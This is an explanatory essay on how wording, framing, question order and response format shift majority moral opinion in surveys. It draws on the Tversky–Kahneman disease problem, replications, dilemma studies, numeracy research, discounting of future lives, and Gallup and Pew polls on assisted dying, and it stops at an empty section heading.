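# How question wording and framing change majority moral opinion in surveys

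## What a survey majority is and what it is asked to prove

Pollsters, psychologists and governments study moral opinion by asking a sample of people whether an act is right, which of two policies they favour, or what a rule should allow. The public usually hears which answer most people gave. Researchers have known since at least the 1940s that the result depends on the question as well as on the issue, and sometimes changing the question reverses the majority.

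The best-known case is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. When they wrote that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When they told other students that 400 people would die under it, 22% chose it. Both groups were judging the same programme, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. A researcher who had used only one of these wordings could honestly report either that most people want the programme or that most don't, depending on the wording.

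A *survey majority* is the answer that more than half of the respondents gave to one particular question. Newspapers tend to report the answer without tying it to that question. A *majority reversal* occurs when one version of a question yields a majority for an answer and another version yields a majority against it, as in the disease problem.

This standard is stricter than requiring a large change. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans said they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", 43% were in favour and 48% against. The added words removed the majority for war without producing a majority against it, because 9% gave neither answer.

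### What can change in a question

The most obvious thing to vary is the description, meaning the words for the act, the people it affects and its consequences. A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by describing a case or option differently while its facts stay the same. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) gives the example of a runaway trolley heading for five workmen. Pulling a lever would send it down a side-track, where it would kill one person. People are more likely to agree with pulling the lever when researchers describe the act as saving the five than as killing the one, although everyone knows in both cases that pulling it saves five people and kills one.

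A writer can also express the same quantity in different numbers, by giving a rate per day or per year, or per 100 people or per 10,000. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* gives the example of a politician who can tell voters how many families lost their homes each day, or multiply by 365 and give the total for the year.

Answers can also change depending on which case, question or option comes first, which is called an *order effect*. In a December 2008 Pew Research Center poll, 88% of people who had just answered a question about George W. Bush's performance as president said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the United States, compared with 78% of those who had not.

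The *response format* is the set and type of answers that respondents may give, such as a forced choice between two options, a list with a third option, a scale, or a "don't know" option. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews research on features such as "don't knows", middle alternatives, and the difference between open questions, which people answer in their own words, and closed questions, which come with a list of answers. Offering a list can create a majority. When Pew asked voters after the 2008 presidential election which one issue had mattered most, 58% picked the economy from a list, while 35% named it when there was no list.

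Moral judgements can be influenced in the same way. *Moral preference reversals* compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two together.

### Equivalent wordings and emphasis framing

*Equivalent wordings* are two descriptions that are true of exactly the same outcomes, such as "200 of 600 saved" and "400 of 600 die." *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman 2001) gives another pair, 5% unemployment and 95% employment. *Emphasis framing* is wording that stresses one consideration over another, so the two versions are not equivalent. In Druckman's example, people tend to support an increase in government spending on the poor when they hear that it will give poor people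 a better chance to get ahead, and tend to oppose it when they hear that it will raise taxes.

As a rough test, two wordings are equivalent if someone who knows one could work out the other by logic or arithmetic alone. Someone told that 200 of 600 people will be saved can work out that 400 will die. But someone told that a policy "helps poor people get ahead" can't work out that "it raises taxes", even if both are true.

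The meaning of a changed answer depends on whether the two wordings are equivalent. Wordings are equivalent if they differ in nothing morally relevant, and Demaree-Cotton points out that a moral judgement is then true under both or under neither. Someone who calls an act right under one wording and wrong under the other must therefore be mistaken at least once, and an observer can know this without knowing which answer is mistaken. This is useful in ethics, where people seldom agree on the correct answers and so have few other ways to detect an error.

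No such conclusion follows when the emphasis changes. A voter who supported the Iraq war until the pollster mentioned thousands of casualties may just have weighed something she had not been thinking about. Druckman holds that competent citizens should not base their preferences on arbitrary features of how someone describes an issue. He still concludes from the research that violations are isolated cases and that citizens mostly use frames "in a competent and well-reasoned manner".

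Some cases are hard to classify as either equivalent wordings or changes of emphasis. In an order effect, people answer the same question in both versions, but Druckman argues that the better unit is the whole block of questions. An earlier question can bring to mind a consideration that people then apply to the next one, so on his account a change of order is more like a change of emphasis. "Forbid" and "not allow" seem to describe the same policy, but "forbid" is a harsh word, and people may hear approval in "allow".

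### How researchers measure a change

In a 1941 article, Donald Rugg tested "forbid" against "allow" with a *split-ballot experiment*, a method pollsters still rely on, in which random halves of the sample receive different versions of a question. Since chance alone decides who gets which version, the halves should hold much the same opinions, and a gap too large to be luck must come from the question. Rugg asked one half whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy and the other half whether it should forbid them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* reports that 75% would not allow the speeches and 54% would forbid them. Despite the 21-point gap, a majority opposed the speeches under either wording. Frankovic, who wrote as director of surveys at CBS News, adds that differences of this size are the exception.

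A split ballot shows how much the overall percentage changes between versions of a question, but not how many individuals would have changed their answer, because each person sees only one version. Demaree-Cotton imagines an experiment in which 90% of people call an act right under one frame and 20% under another. She infers that 70 people in every 100 would have answered differently under the other frame. This holds only if nobody would switch from "wrong" to "right" under the second frame. If 80 in every 100 switched from "right" to "wrong" and 10 switched from "wrong" to "right", the percentages would be the same, but 90 would have changed their answer.

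McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object to the subtraction because it hides differences between people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, likewise argue that comparing separate groups cannot show the extent of framing effects accurately, and they ran a study in which each participant saw both frames.

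In a *within-person design*, the same people answer both versions of a question, so researchers can count how many change their answers. *Consistent respondents* are people who give the same answer under every version tested. If 100 people answer both versions and 60 give the same answer twice, those 60 are consistent respondents. One drawback is that people who see both versions may notice the connection and make their answers match. The design is also uncommon. McDonald and colleagues pooled 109 articles on moral judgements under positive and negative wordings, and found 19 that used it and 86 that compared separate groups.

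Pooling studies requires a common unit, because one team may use a seven-point scale and another a nine-point scale. The usual choice is the *effect size d*, the difference between two groups' average answers, measured in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average.) *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the formula for two separate groups:

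d = (M₁ − M₂) / √[ ((n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ]

M is a group's average answer, n is the number of people in it, and SD is its standard deviation. The expression under the root combines the two groups' spreads into one. Suppose people rate an act from 1 to 7, the average is 5 under one wording and 4 under another, and the standard deviation is 2 in both groups. Then d is 0.5. We can't tell from d alone whether the majority view changed, because that also depends on how evenly opinion was split to begin with.

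### Description, evidence and consent

People who cite a survey majority may be doing any of three things with it, and they often don't make clear which.

People who cite a survey majority may be using it to describe opinion. For this purpose, a majority that changes with the wording is little more than a nuisance, because the pollster can publish both versions of the question with their results. "68% favoured the war, and 43% did when the question mentioned casualties" is a good description of American opinion in January 2003, arguably better than either number alone. But the pollster can no longer simply say "Americans favour war".

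People who cite a survey majority may instead be offering it as evidence that its answer is correct. The mathematical case for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved the first jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that he assumed every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that whether one voter is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as voters are added. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three people is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

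Treating a survey majority as evidence about a moral question presupposes a correct answer that exists independently of the vote, which is contested. Majority reversals under equivalent wordings are a problem for anyone who accepts this, since two opposite majorities cannot both be right. A smaller problem is that Tversky and Kahneman asked students which programme they would favour, and a person can favour a programme without judging that it would be right to adopt it. Anyone who reads the 72% as moral evidence has to assume that the students made that judgement too.

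Finally, a majority can count as consent to a rule. Enough of the people who will live under the rule have agreed to it, and their agreement entitles someone to impose it. People can consent to a foolish rule, but they must have agreed to the rule itself and not merely to one description of it. Druckman starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's view that a democratic government keeps responding to its citizens' preferences. He then imagines that most citizens say yes when officials ask whether they prefer policy A to B, and that the same citizens say yes when asked whether they favour B to A, and he asks, "How can governors possibly be responsive?"

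A pollster can report two contradictory majorities side by side, but a *norm-setter*, meaning a developer, regulator or other body that decides how an AI system should behave, has to turn answers to particular questions into a general rule that will govern cases no respondent saw. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one attempt. The company had about 1,000 people rank four possible replies to each of a set of prompts, and used the rankings and the participants' reasons to propose changes to its Model Spec, which covers both background values and explicit rules, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. OpenAI concedes that deciding whether views on single conversations support a broader rule "is not an exact science", and that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. It also names greater legitimacy as a key goal, so it is seeking something closer to consent than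 to a description of opinion. It did not go back to the participants to ask whether they agreed with the rules it had drawn from their rankings.

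## Gains, losses and numbers in the question

### The disease problem step by step

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, set in the United States, 152 students chose between programmes A and B, and another 155 chose between C and D.

| Programme | Result, as the students read it | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people saved | 72% |
| B | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody | 28% |
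| C | 400 people die | 22% |
| D | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die | 78% |

A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D, since both gambles give a one-in-three chance that everyone lives and a two-in-three chance that everyone dies. Over many epidemics, the gamble would save an average of 200 of the 600 people, the same number that A and C save for certain.

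So a person who cares only about the average number of survivors has no reason to prefer either programme. A person who dislikes gambling with lives should pick the certain one under both descriptions. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, calls risk aversion "a taste, not an error", and a liking for risk is also a taste. But a fixed taste of either kind can't explain why someone would choose A from the first pair and D from the second.

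The students came from Stanford and the University of British Columbia and filled in the questionnaire in class. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

### The explanation from prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its first assumption is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" starts from 600 deaths and counts each survivor as a gain, while someone who reads "400 people will die" starts from no deaths and counts each death as a loss.

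The second assumption is that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. The difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120, and the same holds for losses. In symbols, a person who faces outcome x with probability p and outcome y with probability q values the prospect at

w(p)·v(x) + w(q)·v(y)

where v is the value of an outcome and w is the weight that the person gives to a probability.

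A square root has roughly the right shape for v, so it can illustrate the switch if we treat the weights as equal to the probabilities for now. Saving 200 people for certain is worth √200, or about 14.1. A one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the certain programme has the higher value. For losses, 400 certain deaths come to −√400, or −20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths comes to two-thirds of −√600, or about −16.3, so the gamble is less bad. The same curve therefore makes people cautious about gains and willing to take risks over losses.

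Probability weighting shifts choices in the same direction. Tversky and Kahneman hold that people give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should, which makes a chance of saving 600 people less attractive and a chance of losing 600 less frightening.

Prospect theory also holds that losses hurt more than equal gains please, but this doesn't explain the reversal. Both programmes in the second pair consist of losses, so doubling the weight of every loss changes their values from −20 and −16.3 to −40 and −32.7, and the gamble still has the higher value.

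Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems suggests that being cautious over gains and bold over losses can leave people worse off. They had people make two choices about money at the same time. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% picked, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When the researchers showed the combined odds and amounts to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

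A similar effect appeared with lives. Most respondents thought a sure loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80% chance of losing 100, so they preferred to gamble. When the choice was between a 10% chance of losing 75 lives and an 8% chance of losing 100, most preferred the first. A third version split the question into two stages. There was a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and if it did, one programme meant a sure loss of 75 lives and the other an 80% chance of losing 100. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same choice between 10% and 8%, but most people again preferred the gamble, as they had when the 75 deaths were certain. They seem to have ignored the 90% chance that nobody would die, since it was common to both programmes. Leaving the probabilities unmultiplied was enough to reverse the majority, without any change from "saved" to "die".

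### Replications

Results this neat often shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, gave the disease problem to 36 samples, 25 in the United States and 11 in other countries. It was one of a set of older experiments that every team ran with the same materials. They dropped Tversky and Kahneman's description of the disease as "Asian" and replaced the United States with the country where each team was working.

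Across 6,271 people, the effect was d = 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with d = 1.13 in the original experiment. The team's test statistic implies a gap of about 29 percentage points if the whole sample was split roughly evenly between the certain programme and the gamble, compared with 50 points in 1981. The first experiment therefore overstated the effect by nearly a factor of two, but the effect is still large. It was statistically significant in the expected direction in 86% of the samples and in the opposite direction in none. It varied no more between samples than expected by chance, and neither the country nor whether people took part in a laboratory or online made a detectable difference.

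The money gambles behind prospect theory have also been replicated. In the replication reported in Ars Technica's *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), people again preferred an 80% chance of losing $4,000 to a certain loss of $3,000, and again preferred the certain option for gains, though many of the results were more moderate than the original ones.

A result from Gaines is harder to reconcile with a framing effect. In September and October 2020, he asked 1,000 Americans to imagine running their state's pandemic policy. They were told that lifting every restriction would cause 600 deaths a week, and they chose between two slower ways of reopening, with the same odds as in 1981. Gaines expected people who had lived with such decisions for months to take them seriously. The share who chose the certain option differed by only about 5 points between the "save"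 and "deaths" versions, within the range of chance. A third group read both descriptions together and chose the certain option more often than either other group.

There are a few reasons not to conclude that a real epidemic removes the effect. Gaines's gain version promised to save "200 of those 600 people", which makes it easier to work out that 400 would die. He admits that this wording made the equivalence of the two versions more obvious, but doubts that it explains the result, because the answers furthest from the 1981 figures came from the group who read about deaths. If realism removed the effect, it should also have been weakest among those closest to the disease, but it appeared stronger among them. Among people who knew someone who had died of COVID, 66% chose the certain option in the "save" version and 46% in the "deaths" version, although with 134 people that gap could be due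 to chance. Gaines also compared his estimate with 11 others from 2020. None was as large as the 1981 effect, but most were at least as large as the one Klein and colleagues found. Otterbring and colleagues (2021) found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases.

Some critics say the problem is the phrase "200 people will be saved", which a reader could take to mean at least 200. But Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, found that the effect persists with more precise wording.

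### Saving five or killing one

In the disease problem, the effect of wording is mixed with people's feelings about risk. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, used moral dilemmas in which one set of people or another would die. Half of their participants read a "kill" wording and half read a "save" wording of the same outcomes. In the runaway trolley dilemma, "save" won more agreement than "kill". Prospect theory's account of risk can't explain this difference, because neither choice involves a gamble. The researchers add that the presence and strength of such effects seem to depend on what a particular problem brings to mind. A question writer therefore can't assume that "save" will raise agreement with every proposal by the same amount.

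Demaree-Cotton excludes this experiment and the disease problem from her review of the evidence on moral judgement because participants in both were asked to make a choice rather than a moral judgement. She also suspects that questions about choices produce larger framing effects.

A later experiment, reported in Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), measured something closer to a moral verdict. In its scenario, a man named Carl is on a pier and sees a shark swimming towards five swimmers. He can draw it away by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman in its path. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises. For half of them, the sentence added that this would result in "the five swimmers being saved", and for the other half, in "the fisherman being killed".

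The two versions are equivalent because they contain the same facts. Each ending gives only half of the outcome, and nobody could work out the fisherman's death from the rescue of the swimmers, but every participant had already learned about both from the story.

Lay people agreed significantly less when the sentence ended with the fisherman's death. A reader called Travis, commenting on the researchers' post, suggested that this may be less foolish than it looks. People may take the ending as a hint about what Carl intends, and acts meant to kill are usually worse than acts meant to save. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests Carl wants the fisherman dead, so anyone who reads it that way has misunderstood it. Wiegmann doubted that intentions matter to whether Carl should act, but he accepted that people could be applying a good rule of thumb that goes wrong here. This seems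 the most likely explanation. Even so, a pollster would find different levels of support for the same act depending on how the sentence ended.

### Whether experts do better

Horvath and Wiegmann designed their study to test a popular reply to such findings, the *expertise defence*. Its supporters say that lay people's confusions have no bearing on moral philosophy because irrelevant changes of wording will not sway trained philosophers. If the defence were right, anyone worried about unstable majorities could poll ethicists instead.

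The researchers gave moral philosophers and lay people the same five scenarios, including the shark scenario and a version of the disease problem. Each scenario contained a different irrelevant factor. Across all five, the wording influenced both groups. The influence looked larger among lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disease problem produced the biggest effect, and on the stricter of two statistical tests it was the only scenario that influenced the philosophers. On the looser test, three scenarios influenced the philosophers, and those three plus the shark scenario influenced the lay people.

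So philosophers seem to have an advantage when the only change is from saving to killing. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements* (Wiegmann and Horvath, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that philosophers were less biased than lay people in both the shark case and the disease problem. But when the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asked whether the analysis had been corrected for running several tests at once, Wiegmann said it had not. He said a correction would remove the advantage in the shark case but not in the disease problem, though he would still bet on the shark result holding up if someone repeated the study.

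Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that professional philosophers showed substantial framing effects on a disease problem, as large as those of academics from other fields. Making the philosophers wait and think about other ways of describing the case didn't help, and those who said they already knew about this kind of framing did no better. Gaines repeats Kahneman's story that Tversky got the same result from public-health officials, who met the news with "embarrassed silence".

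Horvath has since taken a firmer view, concluding in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (2022) that this sort of expertise is "largely a myth". The mixed results of his own study might support the milder claim that philosophers resist some irrelevant factors and not others. But he and Wiegmann had already pointed out that nobody can tell which ones by reflection alone. A norm-setter who polled only ethicists would therefore still have to test the wording.

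### People who are good with numbers

Philosophical training may teach the wrong kind of skill. People have to subtract to see that programmes A and C are the same, and they differ in how readily they do so. *Numeracy* is the ability to understand and use numbers, particularly fractions, percentages and probabilities. Researchers usually measure it with a short test, which might include a question such as "If the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000, what percentage of tickets win?"

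In *Numeracy and Decision Making*, Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006) gave people a numeracy test and compared those with higher and lower scores. In one experiment, participants judged the work of several students from their exam results. Some read that a student had got 74% of the answers correct, and others that she had got 26% incorrect. The wording affected the less numerate participants more. In another experiment, participants judged the risk that a psychiatric patient might commit an act of violence after leaving hospital. Some read that 10 out of every 100 similar patients do so, and others that 10% do. Less numerate participants saw less risk when they read the percentage, while the format made little difference to more numerate participants.

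A likely explanation is that people who are comfortable with numbers convert one description into the other without being told to. When they read "74% correct", they also think "26% wrong", so they have both descriptions in mind whichever one the researcher gave them.

But skill with numbers can also lead to worse judgments. Peters and colleagues had one group rate a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise no payment. Another group rated the same bet, except that losers had to pay 5 cents. The second bet is worse, yet among the more numerate participants, it received higher ratings. $9 looks like a lot of money next to a 5-cent loss, and the more numerate participants were the most inclined to compare the two.

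Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, tested the idea on the disease problem. They gave people five variants of the problem and asked them to rate how attractive each option was by itself and to say which they preferred. For highly numerate people, the separate ratings accounted for almost all of their preferences. For less numerate people, the wording had a large additional effect beyond these ratings.

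This is good evidence that the two groups reach their answers differently, but weaker evidence that numerate people are safe from framing. Someone who weighs two options carefully will still be inconsistent if describing the certain option as lives saved makes it look better to her. Numeracy was also not randomly assigned, and people who score well on numeracy tests tend to have more education, so numeracy itself may not be what protects them. The size of a framing effect can depend on who is in a pollster's sample, and a result from university students may understate how much the same two wordings would change the general public's answers.

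### The same lives against a larger total

People respond to the size of the group in danger as well as to how the number of lives is described, even though the group's size has no bearing on how many lives an act would save.

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people about sending aid to Rwandan refugee camps. The aid would save 4,500 lives whatever the camp's size, but people were more willing to send it when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000.

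In another of their experiments, participants were asked to imagine deciding whether to give a medical research institute $10 million, and to say how many lives it would have to save to deserve the money. The median answer was 9,000 lives when the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. That works out to about $1,111 per life in the first case and $100 in the second, though the participants surely did not believe that a life is worth a tenth as much when the disease is more common.

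One explanation is that people respond to the proportion saved. The aid would save 41% of the smaller camp and less than 2% of the larger one, and saving 41% sounds like a success. But people must also give some weight to the number of lives, because in the grant experiment they demanded that 60% of the smaller group be saved and only about 34% of the larger.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call the effect *psychophysical numbing*, after psychophysics, the study of how sensations grow with their causes. People notice one more candle in a dark room but not in a bright one, and they seem to feel deaths in a similar way. The curve from prospect theory gives the same result. With a square root again as the illustration, reducing deaths from 11,000 to 6,500 lowers the badness from about 105 to 81, an improvement of 24. Reducing them from 250,000 to 245,500 lowers it from 500 to about 495.5, an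 improvement of 4.5. The second rescue saves the same number of lives but feels less than a fifth as valuable, because the curve is flatter there.

A donor might sensibly prefer the smaller camp if she thought that the aid could solve its problem for good, or that the larger camp would attract other donors. Such reasons could justify some of the difference, but it is much harder to find one that justifies requiring the same $10 million to save 91,000 more lives.

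An official who reports that a policy would save 4,500 people can therefore raise or lower support for it by also giving the population of a town, the population of a country, or the number of people with the disease. All of these totals can be accurate. The wordings are not strictly equivalent, since nobody can work out the country's population from the town's, but most people would call the added total irrelevant once they noticed it.

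### Lives saved in the future

Governments face a practical version of these problems whenever a rule costs money now and saves lives much later, as rules on pollution or buried waste often do. Economists usually *discount* future benefits, counting a benefit for less the later it comes. Whether they should discount future lives is a moral question, and one way to approach it is to ask the public.

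In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed about 3,000 households, asking respondents to choose between two programmes of equal cost when the government could afford only one. In one version, the first programme would save 100 lives now and the second would save 200 lives in 50 years. By varying the numbers and the delay across respondents, the researchers estimated that the median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six people in 25 years, or about 45 in 100 years.

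If one life now is worth N lives after T years, the yearly discount rate r is the solution of

(1 + r)^T = N

Treating one life saved now as equal to six saved in 25 years implies a discount rate of about 7.4% a year, and treating it as equal to 45 saved in 100 years implies about 3.9%. If the median respondent is indifferent between saving 100 lives now and 600 lives in 25 years, a majority should prefer saving 100 now to saving 500 in 25 years.

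Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, asked the question in several other formats and got very different answers. In one, respondents compared a death from pollution next year with a death from pollution in 100 years, without choosing between programmes. Most said the two deaths were equally bad, which implies that N is 1 and the discount rate is zero.

The choice of question format can affect a regulator's decision. Suppose a rule on buried waste would save 1,000 lives a century from now. At a ratio of 45 to 1, those lives count as about 22 lives today, and the rule will probably fail a comparison with its costs, whereas at 1 to 1 they count as 1,000. The regulator could use either figure in the official analysis and say that it reflects the public's views.

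The people in these surveys may have been consistent. Someone can think that a death in 2094 is exactly as bad as a death in 1994 and still choose the programme that saves lives now, because she doubts that a government can keep a promise for a century or expects doctors to find a treatment by then. The researchers told respondents how many lives each programme would save, but people don't always believe what a survey tells them. Psychophysical numbing may also raise the ratio. If 4,500 future lives don't feel like 45 times as many as 100, the researcher has to offer more of them before respondents switch, and the extra lives look like a discount for time.

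Frederick's format also has a weakness. It's easy to say that two deaths are equally bad, and it's the answer a decent person would expect to give. Someone who gives it may still vote to spend the money on people alive today. But a discount rate for lives is supposed to settle how much a later death matters, and Frederick's format comes closer to that question. The figure of 45 to 1 combines an answer to that question with people's guesses about governments, medicine and the future, and a regulator can't separate them using the survey.

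## The words used for the act and for the verdict

Respondents can convert lives saved into deaths by subtraction, but they have no similar way to convert a word like "suicide" into a neutral one, and there may be no neutral word. Pew Research Center (2026) lists "physician-assisted death", "medical aid in dying" and "physician-assisted suicide" as names for the same practice. *The Right-to-Die Debate and the Tenth Anniversary of Oregon's Death with Dignity* (Masci, 2007) reports that supporters generally prefer "physician aid in dying" because they think "suicide" makes the practice sound worse than it is.

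### Gallup's two questions on assisted dying

In most years since 2001, the polling company Gallup has split its sample randomly in half and asked each half a different question about whether the law should let doctors help incurable patients die. One question was whether doctors should be allowed to "end the patient's life by some painless means", and the other was whether they should be allowed to "assist the patient to commit suicide". The full wordings, which Gallup (2024) published with its results, differ in six ways.

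| | "Painless means" question | "Suicide" question |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the death | None | Suicide |
| Who ends the life | The doctor | The patient, with a doctor's help |
| Method | Painless | Not stated |
| Patient's condition | Incurable disease | Incurable disease and severe pain |
| Who asks for it | The patient and the family | The patient |
| Form of the question | Should doctors be allowed? | Should or should not doctors be allowed? |

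These are some of the results, with the percentage in favour followed by the percentage against:

| Year | "Painless means" | "Suicide" | Gap in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 (July) | 69–26 | 52–42 | 17 |
| 2001 | 65–31 | 68–27 | −3 |
| 2005 | 75–24 | 58–39 | 17 |
| 2013 | 70–27 | 51–45 | 19 |
| 2014 | 69–27 | 58–39 | 11 |
| 2015 | 70–27 | 68–28 | 2 |
| 2024 | 71–26 | 66–30 | 5 |

Gallup asked both questions in 24 years between 1996 and 2024. The wording changed the size of the majority, but more than half of respondents favoured legalisation under both wordings every time. The majority was smallest in 2013, when 51% favoured it under the "suicide" wording. The margin of error was 4 points, so the true figure could have been just under half.

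The margin still matters for judging how settled public opinion is. The share of Americans who said yes to the "painless means" question rose from 37% in 1947 to 53% in 1973, turning a majority against into a majority in favour. That 16-point rise over 26 years was smaller than the gap between Gallup's two wordings in a single week of May 2013.

Swift points out in *Brittany Maynard's Story and Americans' Views on Assisted Suicide* that 2001 was the only year in which the "suicide" question had drawn more support, and that remains true. He mentions that Gallup ran the poll shortly after a well-publicised Florida court case about a patient's feeding tube, but chance alone could explain a 3-point difference. With about 500 people in each half, it can move the gap by around 6 points in either direction. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap's fall from 19 points in 2013 to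 2 points in 2015. Gallup hadn't changed the questions, so the same words must have affected people differently two years later. A pollster therefore can't measure the effect of "suicide" once and subtract it from every later poll.

### What caused the gap

Moore (2005), in *Three in Four Americans Support Euthanasia*, attributed the 2005 gap to the word "suicide". Gallup's report on the 2013 poll added that the "suicide" question leaves out the family and the painless method. Neither report points out that only the "suicide" question mentions severe pain, which presumably increases support. If it does, the other differences must have lowered support by more than the published gap.

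A split ballot can show that the differences together changed people's answers, but not how much each one contributed. To separate their effects fully, Gallup would need a version of the question for every combination. Six differences with two options each would require 64 versions, leaving about 16 respondents per version in a sample of 1,000.

The two questions are also arguably about different acts. In *Most Americans Favor Legal Euthanasia*, Yi uses "euthanasia" for a doctor intentionally ending a patient's life and "doctor-assisted suicide" for patients ending their own lives with a doctor's help. By her count, 11 American jurisdictions allowed doctor-assisted suicide in 2024 and no state allowed euthanasia. Oregon's law, for example, lets a doctor prescribe the drugs but requires that patients take them themselves. The 66% is therefore a closer measure of support for a law like Oregon's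 than the 71%, which measures support for an act the law would still prohibit.

Wording can also reverse the majority within a group without reversing it nationally. In 2005, Moore found that 61% of evangelical Christians supported the "painless means" version and 32% the "suicide" version. He doesn't report how many evangelicals were opposed, but only 3% of all respondents to the "suicide" question had no opinion, so most evangelicals were almost certainly against it. Among rural residents, support was 71% for the "painless means" version and 47% for the "suicide" version. These groups are small parts of half-samples of about 500, so the exact figures are rough, but the 29-point gap among evangelicals is unlikely to be due to chance.

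### Pew's narrower pair

Pew Research Center ran a better test of the word "suicide" in July 2005. It asked half of its respondents whether the law should let doctors provide terminally ill patients with "the means to end their lives", and the other half whether doctors should be allowed to assist such patients "in committing suicide". In both versions, terminally ill patients end their own lives with a doctor's help, so the questions are arguably about the same act.

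Pew Research Center's *Strong Support for Stem Cell Research* (2005) reports that 51% were in favour and 40% against when the question was about giving patients the means to end their lives. When the question described this as suicide, 44% were in favour and 48% against. The larger side changed with the wording, but this falls slightly short of a majority reversal, as it is sometimes described, because 48% is not a majority. Each half-sample had a margin of error of around 4 points, so even the 51% may not have been a true majority.

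The gap in support was 7 points. Two months earlier, Gallup had found a 17-point gap with a less closely matched pair of questions. The two polls differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the word "suicide" produced only part of Gallup's gap, and that the family, the painless method or the doctor's role produced some of the rest.

### Forbidding and not allowing

The verb for what the law should do can affect answers as much as the noun for the act. In the standard example, Rugg's 1941 experiment, 75% of respondents would "not allow" speeches against democracy, but only 54% would "forbid" them. Rugg thought the word "forbid" made "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent" (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*).

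Anyone who would forbid the speeches would presumably also refuse to allow them. If so, the 75% consists of 54% who would forbid them and another 21% who would refuse to allow them but not forbid them. On a closer issue, a gap of that size could change which side had the majority. If 60% would not allow something and the gap were again 21 points, 39% would forbid it, and each side could cite a poll in its favour.

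Researchers have found the same asymmetry many times since. Schuman and Presser ran a long series of wording experiments in the 1970s that included a question about forbidding X-rated films. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) pooled results from such studies, and respondents were again more likely to say "no" than "yes" when asked whether to forbid something. The usual explanation, which is close to Rugg's, is that "forbid" sounds extreme.

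*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* offers a more precise account, based on experiments, in which respondents consult much the same attitude whichever verb they read but translate it into "yes" or "no" differently. For example, someone who mildly dislikes the speeches says "no" to allowing them, because "yes" would sound like approval, and "no" to forbidding them, because "yes" would sound like wanting the police to stop them. On this account, the two questions measure the attitude equally well, but it is a mistake to count a "no" to allowing the speeches as a vote for a ban.

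This explanation is more convincing than the idea that people simply like to agree. A habit of agreeing would have inflated support both for forbidding the speeches and for allowing them, and Rugg found the opposite. Some people do like to agree, though, and the effect can be large. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which Schuman and Presser asked one group whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 59.6% agreed. Another group read the statement with the two causes swapped, and 43.2% disagreed. If nearly everyone else in that group agreed, most people blamed individuals in the first version and society in the second.

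None of these experiments can show which verb a pollster should use. Kalton and Schuman note that a split ballot tests whether answers are consistent, and that researchers have no outside record of a person's true opinion to check the answers against, as they might for income.

### Legal, acceptable, wrong

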